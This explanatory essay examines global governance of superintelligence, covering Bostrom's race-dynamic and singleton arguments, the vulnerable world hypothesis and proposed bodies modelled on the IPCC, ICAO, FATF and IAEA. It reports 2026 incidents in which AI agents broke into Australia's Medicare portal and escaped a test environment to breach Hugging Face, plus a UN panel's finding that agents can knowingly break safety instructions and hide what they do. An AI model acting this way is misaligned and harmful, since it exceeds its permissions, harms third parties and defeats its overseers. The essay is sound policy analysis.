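# Governing superintelligence through global institutions: Bostrom's argument, the rival proposals and the evidence

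## Why superintelligence raises a political problem

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower standard, met by AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2016), Nick Bostrom (a philosopher then at the University of Oxford), Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn described what superintelligence might bring. Cheap machines could take over almost all human labour, including scientific research. Early versions might quickly build better ones, and economic growth might speed up by several orders of magnitude. The three authors assumed this scenario, without arguing that it would happen, and asked what good policy would look like if it did.

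The companies that build the most capable AI models of their day are called frontier developers. As of December 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, offer the strongest publicly available models, and the leading developers also have stronger unreleased ones. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and these trail the leaders by some months. So a handful of private companies, most of them under one country's law, make the decisions that most affect how the technology develops.

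The word "superintelligence" has recently acquired a second meaning. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, published by the White House as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directing federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI". The order changed the name but not the definition. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that it uses the definition in existing US law, under which AI is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. That definition is broad enough to include spam filters. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

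Usage is still uneven. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative to strengthen the AI supply chain, has "Super Intelligence" near the top but "AI" in four places below. Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered California's agencies to keep the old term. China has accepted the new term for a planned dialogue with the United States, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Writers on global institutions use "superintelligence", as one word, in the older and far more demanding sense.

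### Obedient machines and their owners

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) divides the challenge of extremely advanced AI into two problems. The control problem is the technical one of getting an AI system to behave as its builders intended. The political problem is how to bring about a situation in which the people or institutions that such AI empowers use it for the common good.

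Suppose engineers solve the control problem completely and give one country's government a superintelligent system that carries out every instruction exactly as the government means it. The government still chooses what to ask for. It might order cures for the main causes of death and publish them. It might also order a way to disable other countries' nuclear forces, or surveillance that its own citizens cannot escape, and the system would do that work just as well. Foreigners have no say in these orders. Citizens have the say their constitution gives them, but some of that influence has always depended on governments needing soldiers, officials and taxpayers to cooperate. A government with machines that could replace nearly all labour would need that cooperation less.

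The owner's good intentions would help but would not solve the problem, because other governments cannot see them and an election or a coup can replace the people who hold them. A rival that expects to be at the owner's mercy in two years has a reason to steal the technology, sabotage it or rush its own project now.

A modest lead in AI seems to be a matter of ordinary politics. States already differ enormously in power, and weaker ones survive through alliances, trade and deterrence. But alliances and deterrence would not protect them from a state with what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Much of the disagreement over global institutions is about how likely a lead of that size is.

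A remedy for one of these two problems can make the other worse. Bostrom drew his distinction while asking whether AI developers should publish their code and methods. Elon Musk, explaining why he had helped to found OpenAI, had said that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". Bostrom agreed that openness would make a single developer less likely to monopolise the benefits, which helps with the political problem. But openness would also bring more teams close to the leading developer. If a safety method takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system works, a developer with a long lead can wait for it and stay ahead, but a developer in a tight race may lose first place to someone less careful.

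### How sensible choices add up to a bad result

A tight race can be dangerous even if no one is reckless. In an example with invented numbers, two developers, A and B, are equally close to superintelligence, and each must choose between working carefully and rushing. The first to finish wins a prize worth 100, and the other gets nothing. If both work at the same pace, each has an even chance of winning; if only one rushes, that one wins for certain. A carefully built system is safe, while a rushed one has a 30% risk of causing a catastrophe that destroys the prize. The average payoffs are as follows.

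| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 0, B gets 70 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 70, B gets 0 | A gets 35, B gets 35 |

If B is careful, A gets 50 by being careful and 70 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets nothing by being careful and 35 by rushing. A therefore does better by rushing, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both rush and get 35 each, with a 30% risk of catastrophe, when they could both have been careful and had 50 each with no risk. This is a coordination problem, in which each party's best separate choice leads to a result that all of them like less than one they could reach together. Game theorists call this particular pattern of payoffs the prisoner's dilemma.

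In a race dynamic, the same pressure leads real developers to give up safety in order to be first. Bostrom and colleagues expected developers in a race to invest less in safety research and to be less willing to accept delays while they installed and tested control methods. They would also have less room for methods that use a lot of computing power or make the system perform worse. Bostrom gave the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, a handicap that only a developer well ahead of the others could accept. He added that the more teams there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards, and the harder it becomes for all of them to agree not to. There are both formal models and evidence on whether competition really has this effect.

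The table also roughly shows how an institution could help. Suppose an outside body could reliably detect rushing and impose a penalty worth 40 on any developer that rushed. Rushing would then be worth 30 against a careful rival and minus 5 against a rushing one, so being careful would be better in both cases. A world order with one highest-level decision-making agency, which Bostrom calls a singleton, could impose such a penalty on anyone, but a narrower agreement might also be able to impose it.

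How the developers value catastrophe matters just as much. The table values it at 0, no worse than losing the race, which is strange for a disaster that might kill everyone. If catastrophe instead counts as minus 100 and strikes both developers whichever of them causes it, rushing against a careful rival brings 40, less than the 50 that comes from care. Against a rushing rival, care brings minus 30 and rushing brings 5. Each developer then wants to be careful if it trusts the other to be careful, and wants to rush if it does not. This version needs no penalty, but the developers need a trustworthy way to check on each other, which inspectors could supply. People who fear superintelligence more should therefore expect agreement to be easier, provided that the leading developers and governments share the fear.

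### A cost that fell on Australia

That table leaves out the rest of the world, although a catastrophe would affect it too. A small incident in 2026 showed how a developer's decisions in one country can harm another.

In June an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own using software and the internet, was researching a question about medical spending inside OpenAI. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, early on 19 June Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and took public and non-public data. This sequence comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public products, according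 to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the breach, by emailing a public address for reporting security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the email the next day. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then disclosed the breach at the United Nations General Assembly.

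The direct harm appears to have been slight. OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the model had reached patient-level records, personal information or credentials. It apologised for both the breach and its handling of it in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The breach was a failure of control, since nobody at OpenAI had meant the agent to break in. But it also raises a political problem, because Australia had no say over the training run and no right to inspect it, and depended on a foreign company to find and report the breach.

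Albanese has since announced a regulator with power to enforce safety standards, including a duty to report such incidents quickly, on every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026). This gives Australia leverage over companies that value its market, but it would have very little over a developer with no business there or a foreign government's own project.

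### The bodies that proposals borrow from

*International AI Institutions*, a review of the literature, describes five routes to international governance. One country could regulate AI in the hope of effects beyond its borders. States could apply existing international law to AI, adapt existing organisations, create new ones modelled on old ones, or design something without precedent. The review covers 49 proposals for new AI institutions. Most of the debate over superintelligence draws on a few familiar models.

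| Main function | Body | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Assess | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | It reviews climate research for governments and does not prescribe policy. |
| Set standards | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | This United Nations agency sets standards for civil aviation and audits how well states oversee their own airlines and airports. |
| Set standards | Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | It sets standards against money laundering and publicly lists countries that fall short. |
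| Inspect | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | It promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and checks, through declarations, accounting and inspections known as safeguards, that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. |
| Build jointly | CERN | European states founded this laboratory near Geneva to share the cost of particle physics research that few could afford alone. |
| Build jointly | Intelsat | It began in 1964 as a consortium of states that jointly owned and ran a communications satellite network, and became a private company in 2001. |

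The functions overlap in practice, as the IAEA's double mandate shows, and some proposals for AI combine several of them. States created most of these bodies decades ago, and *International AI Institutions* warns that people who reason from such examples often underestimate how much world politics has changed since. Governments now tend to extend existing rules and organisations to new subjects before creating new organisations, and the United States has moved away from treaties towards non-binding agreements.

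## Bostrom's argument for global coordination

Bostrom developed his case for global coordination over about fifteen years, and no single text contains all of it. Together, his writings support an argument with four premises.

1. Superintelligence could give whoever controls it decisive power over everyone else.
2. Several developers are competing to build it.
3. Their competition can produce an outcome that none of them wants and none of them can prevent alone.
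4. Only an agency able to bind all of them can reliably prevent that outcome.

If all four are true, anyone who wants to avoid the outcome has a reason to want such an agency.

The claim about decisive power comes from chapter 5 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which Katja Grace summarised for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 7* (2014). Whether a project can gain a decisive strategic advantage depends largely on the speed of the takeoff, Bostrom's word for the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In his historical examples, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If the lead is six months and the takeoff lasts three months, the leader has superintelligence before its nearest rival begins its own takeoff. If the takeoff lasts ten years, the two are at nearly the same stage throughout.

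Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who contributed a dissent to Grace's summary, thinks new technologies normally spread too widely for this to happen. A small group with a better method still does less research than the rest of the world combined, so the world overtakes it, and the group usually gains more by selling its technology than by hoarding it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. When a reader objected that the team would only need to outmatch the world's armies, Christiano replied that even a thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than those armies.

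His figure depends heavily on the size of the project, since by the same reasoning a developer spending $100 billion would need only a hundredfold gain. Christiano also accepted that a very fast jump in capability would bring a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. So he and Bostrom mainly disagree about how likely such a jump is. Even if Christiano is right, developers and governments that believe a decisive advantage is possible may still race for one.

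Few people would now dispute that developers are competing. In *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, his slides for a January 2017 talk, Bostrom suggested that the leading developer might be a couple of years ahead of its nearest follower if AI research were mostly closed, and a few months ahead if it were very open. The gaps between today's leading developers are closer to the second estimate.

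Bostrom based his claim that competition can trap everyone on the race dynamic, which he discussed again in a note to *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The same paper illustrates the trap with an example from nuclear history. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a fusion reaction in the air or the oceans, but calculations indicated that it would not. Bostrom imagines that the calculations had instead left a 1% chance of destroying all life, and that settling the matter would have taken another ten years. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would presumably have wanted humanity to wait, but they also feared a German bomb and might have decided that the test was worth the risk. The test could therefore have gone ahead even though nobody wanted a catastrophe and everyone might have preferred that all sides wait.

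The argument depends mostly on the remaining claim, that only a binding agency can help. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) wrote that some coordination problems "may be unsolvable" in a world with many independent agencies at the top. In 2019 he went further and argued that effective global governance is needed to solve international coordination problems reliably. In both texts, he had in mind something much broader than a treaty organisation.

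### What counts as a singleton

Bostrom borrowed the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with only one member. He uses it for a world order with one agency at the top. That agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and could control the main features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that no one else is strong enough to thwart, or a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominates the world. Bostrom also counts cases in which nobody is in charge. If all advanced cultures came to hold fundamentally the same values, those values and the people who held them would together form an "agency" in his broad sense. A moral code that required its followers to favour one another could also become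 a singleton, because once enough people followed and enforced it, everyone else would have a selfish reason to join. A government of the whole Earth, however, would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within its reach.

A singleton also doesn't have to run everything. It could contain many groups with different aims, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their representatives could choose its goals. A superintelligent machine acting as a singleton might enforce a few rules, such as a ban on certain weapons, and otherwise be almost undetectable in daily life.

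All these arrangements can solve global coordination problems, but they need not share any aims, which is why Bostrom says that a singleton could be "good, bad, or neutral". A good one could prevent arms races and a wasteful race to colonise space, and stop a single state or elite from using a technological lead to take most of the world's resources. But if a bad one formed, the whole civilisation would go bad with it. In a world of many states, a country with a ruinous economic system loses people to emigration and may lose a war, and its citizens can see better-run societies elsewhere and copy them. A bad singleton would have no other societies to compete with it or offer an example. Surveillance and mind-control technology might also let it prevent internal challenges permanently.

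Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, partly because human societies have grown from bands into chiefdoms, states and international organisations. This forecast gives no reason to welcome one. He also distinguished the number of agencies at the top from the number of people with influence over them. In his paper on openness, he pointed out that one can oppose a small group capturing the future and still favour a singleton, because a singleton could give many people a say.

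The breadth of the concept is a problem for his argument. In the openness paper, he in effect described a singleton as any regime that has solved the major global coordination problems. By that definition, the claim that only a singleton could solve them all is trivially true, since whatever solved them would count as one. A government can use the claim to decide what to build only if it specifies a particular kind of agency, and a treaty organisation is not an obvious candidate. The IAEA cannot tax anyone or redraw a border, and it has no forces to defeat a state that defies it.

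### Collaboration before the race is over

Chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* deals more with practical politics. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a later summary for the same reading group, Bostrom expected collaboration between projects to bring five benefits. Developers would take more care over safety. Progress would be slower, allowing more considered responses. Conflict over the race would do less damage, developers would share more ideas about safety, and the gains would be more equally distributed.

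The wealth at stake might also make a bargain easier to reach. Most people would rather have half of an enormous fortune for certain than toss a coin for all of it, because the second billion would improve their lives much less than the first. If superintelligence creates vast wealth, governments and companies might likewise prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble. But Bostrom saw that if money could buy extra years of life, the second billion might be worth almost as much as the first, which would make the gamble more attractive.

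One advantage of agreeing early is that parties who do not yet know who will win have reason to insure themselves against losing, but at that stage they are also less likely to think the subject important. Bostrom suggested only a general early commitment to develop superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity. Any later joint international project might need security so strict that it would be almost completely isolated from the rest of the world.

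Refusing to collaborate may not keep power divided if the winner of a race can dominate the world. States that decline to share authority now could later come under a single authority that they had no part in designing. Bostrom raised this possibility himself, and it weakens the objection that collaboration is dangerous because it concentrates power. The more likely it is that someone would win outright, the weaker that objection becomes.

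Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher whose reply appears in *Superintelligence 28*, observed that many of Bostrom's proposals depend on low recalcitrance. Recalcitrance is Bostrom's term for how strongly a system resists efforts to make it more intelligent, so when it is low, a given effort brings fast progress. A highly secretive international project makes sense if a few months of work could settle the future of the world, but much less sense if AI improves through a long series of small steps. In that case, companies would sell each improvement as it came, rivals would copy it, and governments would have time to respond to problems they could see. Brundage accepted that recalcitrance might well be low, but he wanted proposals that would suit other cases too. He also thought "AI" was too broad a category for planning cooperation, because how urgently states need to cooperate, and on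 what, depends on the kind of system developers are building.

Progress since then has been fast, but it has come in many steps, from several companies that have stayed close to one another in capability. This gives some support to Brundage, and to agreements that states can revise as the technology changes rather than a single sealed laboratory that they would have to design correctly at the start. A much faster takeoff is still possible later, when AI systems do most of the research.

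Another of the five benefits is doubtful for a different reason. In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, an essay he later revised to cover Bostrom's book, Tomasik (2013) noted that rivals who keep their safety ideas secret also hide their ideas for making AI more capable. Rivalry therefore slows dangerous progress as well as safety work, and Tomasik could not tell which effect was larger. Likewise, collaboration could speed up AI if the partners pooled everything they knew. To get both more safety and slower progress, partners would have to share safety methods while restricting the rest, which is hard to do because some methods for controlling a system also make it more useful.

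### The urn of inventions

Bostrom makes his most general argument for global governance in the 2019 paper, where AI is one of several examples. He compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, and some have been shades of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. "We can invent but we cannot un-invent," he writes, so we could not put a black ball back in the urn.

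A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments could not have removed those materials from the world or kept the method secret for long, and out of millions of people a few would have wanted to destroy a city. Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that bombs turned out to be difficult to make, because physicists did not know in advance that they would be.

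The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

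- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when vital security interests are involved.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He distinguishes four ways a technology could make the world vulnerable.

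| Vulnerability | What goes wrong | His illustration | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can cause it. | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from common materials. | Policing that stops attacks beforehand, and global governance to make every state provide it |
| Type 2a | A few powerful actors gain strong incentives to do something devastating. | A nuclear power can strike first and escape retaliation. | Global governance |
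| Type 2b | Very many people each gain from a slightly harmful act, and the harms add up. | Greenhouse gases cause several times as much warming as they really do. | Global governance, with ordinary enforcement inside each state |
| Type 0 | A technology has a hidden risk, and well-coordinated people go ahead by mistake. | A physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the planet. | More caution and better assessment of risks |

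Bostrom places a dangerous race to superintelligence under Type 2a, but superintelligence could create other vulnerabilities. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom and colleagues suggested that it might discover a cheap and easily built doomsday device, which would be a Type 1 vulnerability. If every developer wrongly believed that the control problem was solved, the result would be a Type 0 disaster. A global agency would not prevent that unless it judged the risk better than the developers did.

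#### Why policing and global governance

A world with such a vulnerability could protect itself in four ways. It could restrict technology, change people's motives, police individuals much more effectively, or create strong global governance. Bostrom thinks that stopping technological development altogether is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, because it would mean permanent stagnation. Slowing selected dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones is more sensible, but often it only delays the danger.

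Changing people's motives would do little to reduce the risk from technologies that make mass destruction easy. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to do so with a new weapon, and for some weapons one would be enough. Changing motives would help more where the danger comes from a handful of powerful states. A tempting first strike would be far less alarming if the states that could launch it felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

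The remaining options are policing and governance. To show how far policing might have to go, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings in real time, and officers intervene when something looks suspicious. He says the Orwellian name is deliberate. If the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world output. But a state with perfect control of its own territory might still launch a first strike or refuse to cut its emissions. He concludes that the world therefore also needs an authority that can make states cooperate even when they have strong reasons not to.

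Universal surveillance, the alarming half of Bostrom's conclusion, is meant to address the danger from individuals and has little to do with a race between states or large companies. Bostrom thought that stronger domestic surveillance might make treaties easier to verify, but that it could just as plausibly make conflict between states worse. Someone can therefore accept his reasons for governing an AI race globally and still reject universal surveillance.

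#### Whether the world could wait

Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to build these capacities once a black ball comes into view. States take years to negotiate an agreement and set up the means to carry it out, and the danger might become clear only shortly before they needed protection. He points to the Cold War, when both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could annihilate them. Getting rid of most of their weapons could have greatly reduced the risk and would have saved the world more than $10 trillion, but they achieved only limited disarmament after decades of effort.

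That history can also support the opposite view. No one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and only nine states have them, although the world has never had the strong governance that Bostrom describes. Scholars dispute whether this was a success for treaties and deterrence or a lucky escape. Bostrom cites a 2013 estimate that the United States and the Soviet Union had a less than 50% chance of avoiding nuclear war, but he also notes that Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller thought such a war was always very unlikely. Readers who agree with them will think that weaker institutions can cope with very dangerous technologies. Bostrom also mentions a clearer success, the Montreal Protocol, through which states phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

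Bostrom argues that the hypothesis gives a pro tanto reason for more surveillance or global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. The strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not claim to have settled whether the world should have more of either. Among the drawbacks, he lists the risk that a pernicious ideology captures a world government and prevents any alternative from showing that life could be better. He deliberately says almost nothing in the paper about how much weight such drawbacks should carry.

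### Other routes to coordination

A reader can accept all of this without favouring a global institution. Bostrom and colleagues named two ways to prepare for a catastrophic failure of coordination. One is to improve global governance gradually. The other is to prefer a path of development that gives some actor a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world if the danger became great enough. That actor might take central control of the dangerous technology, or monitor everyone else closely enough to stop them using it for destruction. Bostrom and colleagues called the general aim "conditional stabilization" because it calls for drastic measures only if catastrophe would otherwise follow.

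Bostrom took the same position in 2019. For the purposes of the vulnerable world hypothesis, one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency would in theory suffice. He remarked that a world with such a superpower would already have a weak or latent form of global governance. The hypothesis does not require the superpower to act legitimately.

The main attraction of this route is speed. Events could move very quickly once superintelligence was near, so Bostrom and colleagues wanted a capacity to impose global arrangements much faster than states usually negotiate and ratify treaties. A dominant state would not have to wait for reluctant governments to sign.

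But the route has a serious flaw as an answer to a race, because it gives rivals stronger reasons to rush or to attack the leader first. If they expect the winner to become the world's guardian, they have more to gain from winning and more to fear from losing. Bostrom warned in 2005 that trying to create a singleton by force could be costly and risky where opponents still had significant power. Zweibelson (2023), a strategist at US Space Command, calls a related tension the "singleton paradox": an AI singleton might end war altogether, or it might start a catastrophic war between those who have one and those who are trying to build their own. Even if the route succeeded, everyone else would depend on the good intentions of a single government.

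Less drastic arrangements are also possible. A national government can already bind the companies within its territory. If the United States and China each controlled their own developers, global coordination would require only an agreement between the two governments, at least until other countries caught up. For a similar reason, Tomasik thought a race between governments could easily be preferable to one among a dozen private developers, which might find compromise impossible.

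Bostrom's practical advice in the 2017 slides was more modest than creating a world authority. He recommended laying the foundations for trusted leading groups to coordinate their research or, ideally, pool it. These groups should be able to withhold results until sharing them was safe, and should credibly commit to sharing benefits and influence. Such a collaboration could begin without most governments, but its members would need a way to check that partners had no secret projects and a way to deal with outside developers.

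Katzke and Futerman (2024) raise a more fundamental challenge about the incentives themselves. In *The Manhattan Trap*, they argue that the assumptions behind an American race to superintelligence also show that racing is self-defeating. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and states care above all about survival, then a race raises the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI, and it also threatens liberal democracy at home. They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint as long as it can trust the others to hold back too. The two-developer example has this form when catastrophe is worth minus 100 to both developers.

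If they are right, the claim that only a binding agency can help is too strong, since inspections without penalties might be enough. But their conclusion depends on what leaders believe. A government that thinks the risk of losing control is small, or that expects to win quickly and without a war, will be tempted to rush even if it trusts its rival completely. Restraining that government would take penalties or some other change in its incentives. Bostrom designed his remedy for this harder case, in which states have very strong reasons to break an agreement or refuse to sign it.

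### What a treaty body would require

Bostrom's argument establishes that if superintelligence could bring decisive power, and if competition to build it is as dangerous as he fears, then relying on each developer's separate judgement is unsafe and some capacity to restrain all of them would be valuable. It does not establish whether that capacity should belong to one state, a few states or an international organisation. The argument also requires a very reliable solution, and someone content with a large reduction in risk could accept much less than a singleton. Even in his 2019 paper, Bostrom asks only for the power to settle the gravest coordination problems, which would leave states free to disagree about everything else.

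An advocate of a treaty body has to make several further claims. Inspectors would have to find a forbidden project early enough for other states to act. The leading states would have to join, and stay even when leaving offered them a chance of dominance. The body would also have to keep up with the technology. Bostrom and colleagues allowed that it could do so either through faster decisions or through slower development that gave ordinary negotiation time to work. Since treaty bodies rarely act quickly, the case for one is stronger if it can also slow development.

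The advocate also needs a claim about values, namely that authority shared among states would be safer or fairer than rule by whichever country built superintelligence first. The vulnerable world hypothesis doesn't address this, but Bostrom's older worry about bad singletons is relevant. A treaty body whose members can refuse, delay and leave is a less reliable coordinator than a dominant superpower, but for the same reason it would be easier to escape if it went wrong.

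## The case for an international agency that assesses and inspects

A treaty body for AI could publish reports, grade governments or send inspectors into data centres, and each of these steps would require states to give up more than the one before. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divides the possible tasks among four institutions.

| Institution | What it would do | Models | Main difficulty |
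|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Assess the opportunities and risks of advanced AI for governments | IPCC | The science is young, and governments may politicise it |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance | ICAO, FATF, IAEA | Standards take years to write, and states may not join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give more countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poor countries, and the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Useful systems may also have dangerous uses |
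| AI Safety Project | Bring researchers together to work on safety | CERN | It needs access to the leading models, and may draw researchers away from developers |

Most calls for an agency combine the commission with some version of the governance organisation. They include the collaborative mainly as a reward for states that accept rules. The safety project more closely resembles the proposals for joint development.

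### A panel of scientists

A government that thinks the danger is imaginary will not admit inspectors to reduce it. In the example of the two developers, fear of a shared catastrophe made each willing to be careful if it could trust the other. Even a body that only established how large the risk is might therefore change what states are willing to do. The IPCC has assessed the risks of climate change since 1988. Ho and colleagues note that one of its recent assessments had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers.

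AI now has a counterpart, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. The Assembly appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair it. Its annual reports are to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. They exclude military uses of AI, which is a large omission for anyone worried about a decisive strategic advantage.

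The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, covering seven areas from the science of AI to child safety. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes its central difficulty, which is that policymakers need evidence before they act, but it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. Bengio said science could not currently guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

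A few days later, governments discussed the report in Geneva at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the same UN resolution had set up. Delegations from 163 countries attended, including more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The four themes were safety, the opportunities of AI, unequal access to it, and human rights, according to Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The meeting produced a non-binding summary by its two chairs.

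In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announced its most pointed work so far, a brief on an incident involving OpenAI's agents, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). That summer, during an internal test of hacking ability, the agents had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bengio said in the announcement that the three conditions researchers had long named for losing control of an AI system had now occurred together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The panel blamed neglected basic security, but was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control.

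That brief appeared about two months after the break-in, which is very quick for the UN. One reason is that the panel's findings need no approval from the UN or its members. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which is slow and invites bargaining over words but makes it harder for them to dispute the text later. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes the balance between scientific credibility and political legitimacy as fragile, and the panel has so far leaned towards credibility.

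The panel's weak point is that it cannot compel a developer to hand over logs or models. When something goes wrong inside a private company, the panel depends on what the company and outside investigators release. *International AI Institutions* reports an objection from Bak-Coleman and colleagues that researchers on digital technology often cannot get the data they need, whereas climate scientists have rich data and well-understood mechanisms. Even good evidence may not be enough: annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since the IPCC began work.

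### Grading governments

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a more forceful agency in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Their International AI Organization would set standards for how states oversee AI developers and certify the states that met them, rather than certifying companies or models. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states specialised chips.

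Aviation shows how this can work. ICAO cannot ground an aeroplane, but it publishes the serious failings its audits find and leaves other governments to act. In January 2015 its auditors found serious failings at Thailand's regulator, and within weeks Japan and South Korea refused new flights by Thai airlines. ICAO made its warning public in June. Thailand set up a new aviation authority and rechecked its international airlines, and ICAO withdrew the warning in October 2017.

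FATF works similarly on money laundering, and its "grey list" names countries with serious weaknesses that have promised to fix them. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that listing cuts a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Many states outside FATF follow its standards, and Ho and colleagues think they do so because they believe it serves their own interests.

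The approach has advantages for AI. Inspectors would deal mostly with regulators, so they would see few company secrets. A group of countries with large markets could start without the others, which would then have a commercial reason to join.

But the pressure falls hardest on countries that need foreign markets and foreign chips, and the countries closest to superintelligence need them least. In aviation, Thailand wanted access to Japanese airports more than Japan wanted Thai airlines. If the United States refused to be certified, members could punish it only by giving up the strongest models in the world. The scheme also covers only civilian AI, so a government could be certified while its armed forces ran their own project.

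Certification also allows a good deal of failure. FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactorily put its recommendations into law, up from 36% a decade earlier, but that many still did poorly at stopping money laundering in practice. Those failures are tolerable because each case of money laundering does limited damage. If a single uncontrolled AI project could be catastrophic, a competent regulator in nearly every country is not enough, and someone has to inspect the projects themselves.

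### How nuclear safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual model for this kind of inspection. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, every member except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material.

The state first declares its nuclear material and gives the agency the design of each facility that handles it. Inspectors visit to check both. From then on, the state reports every significant change.

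The next step is accounting, which works like stocktaking in a warehouse. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 60 kg. It should have 80 kg left. If the staff measure everything and find 79.5 kg, half a kilogram is unaccounted for. Some plutonium sticks to pipes and filters, and no measurement is exact, so inspectors have to judge whether these explain the gap.

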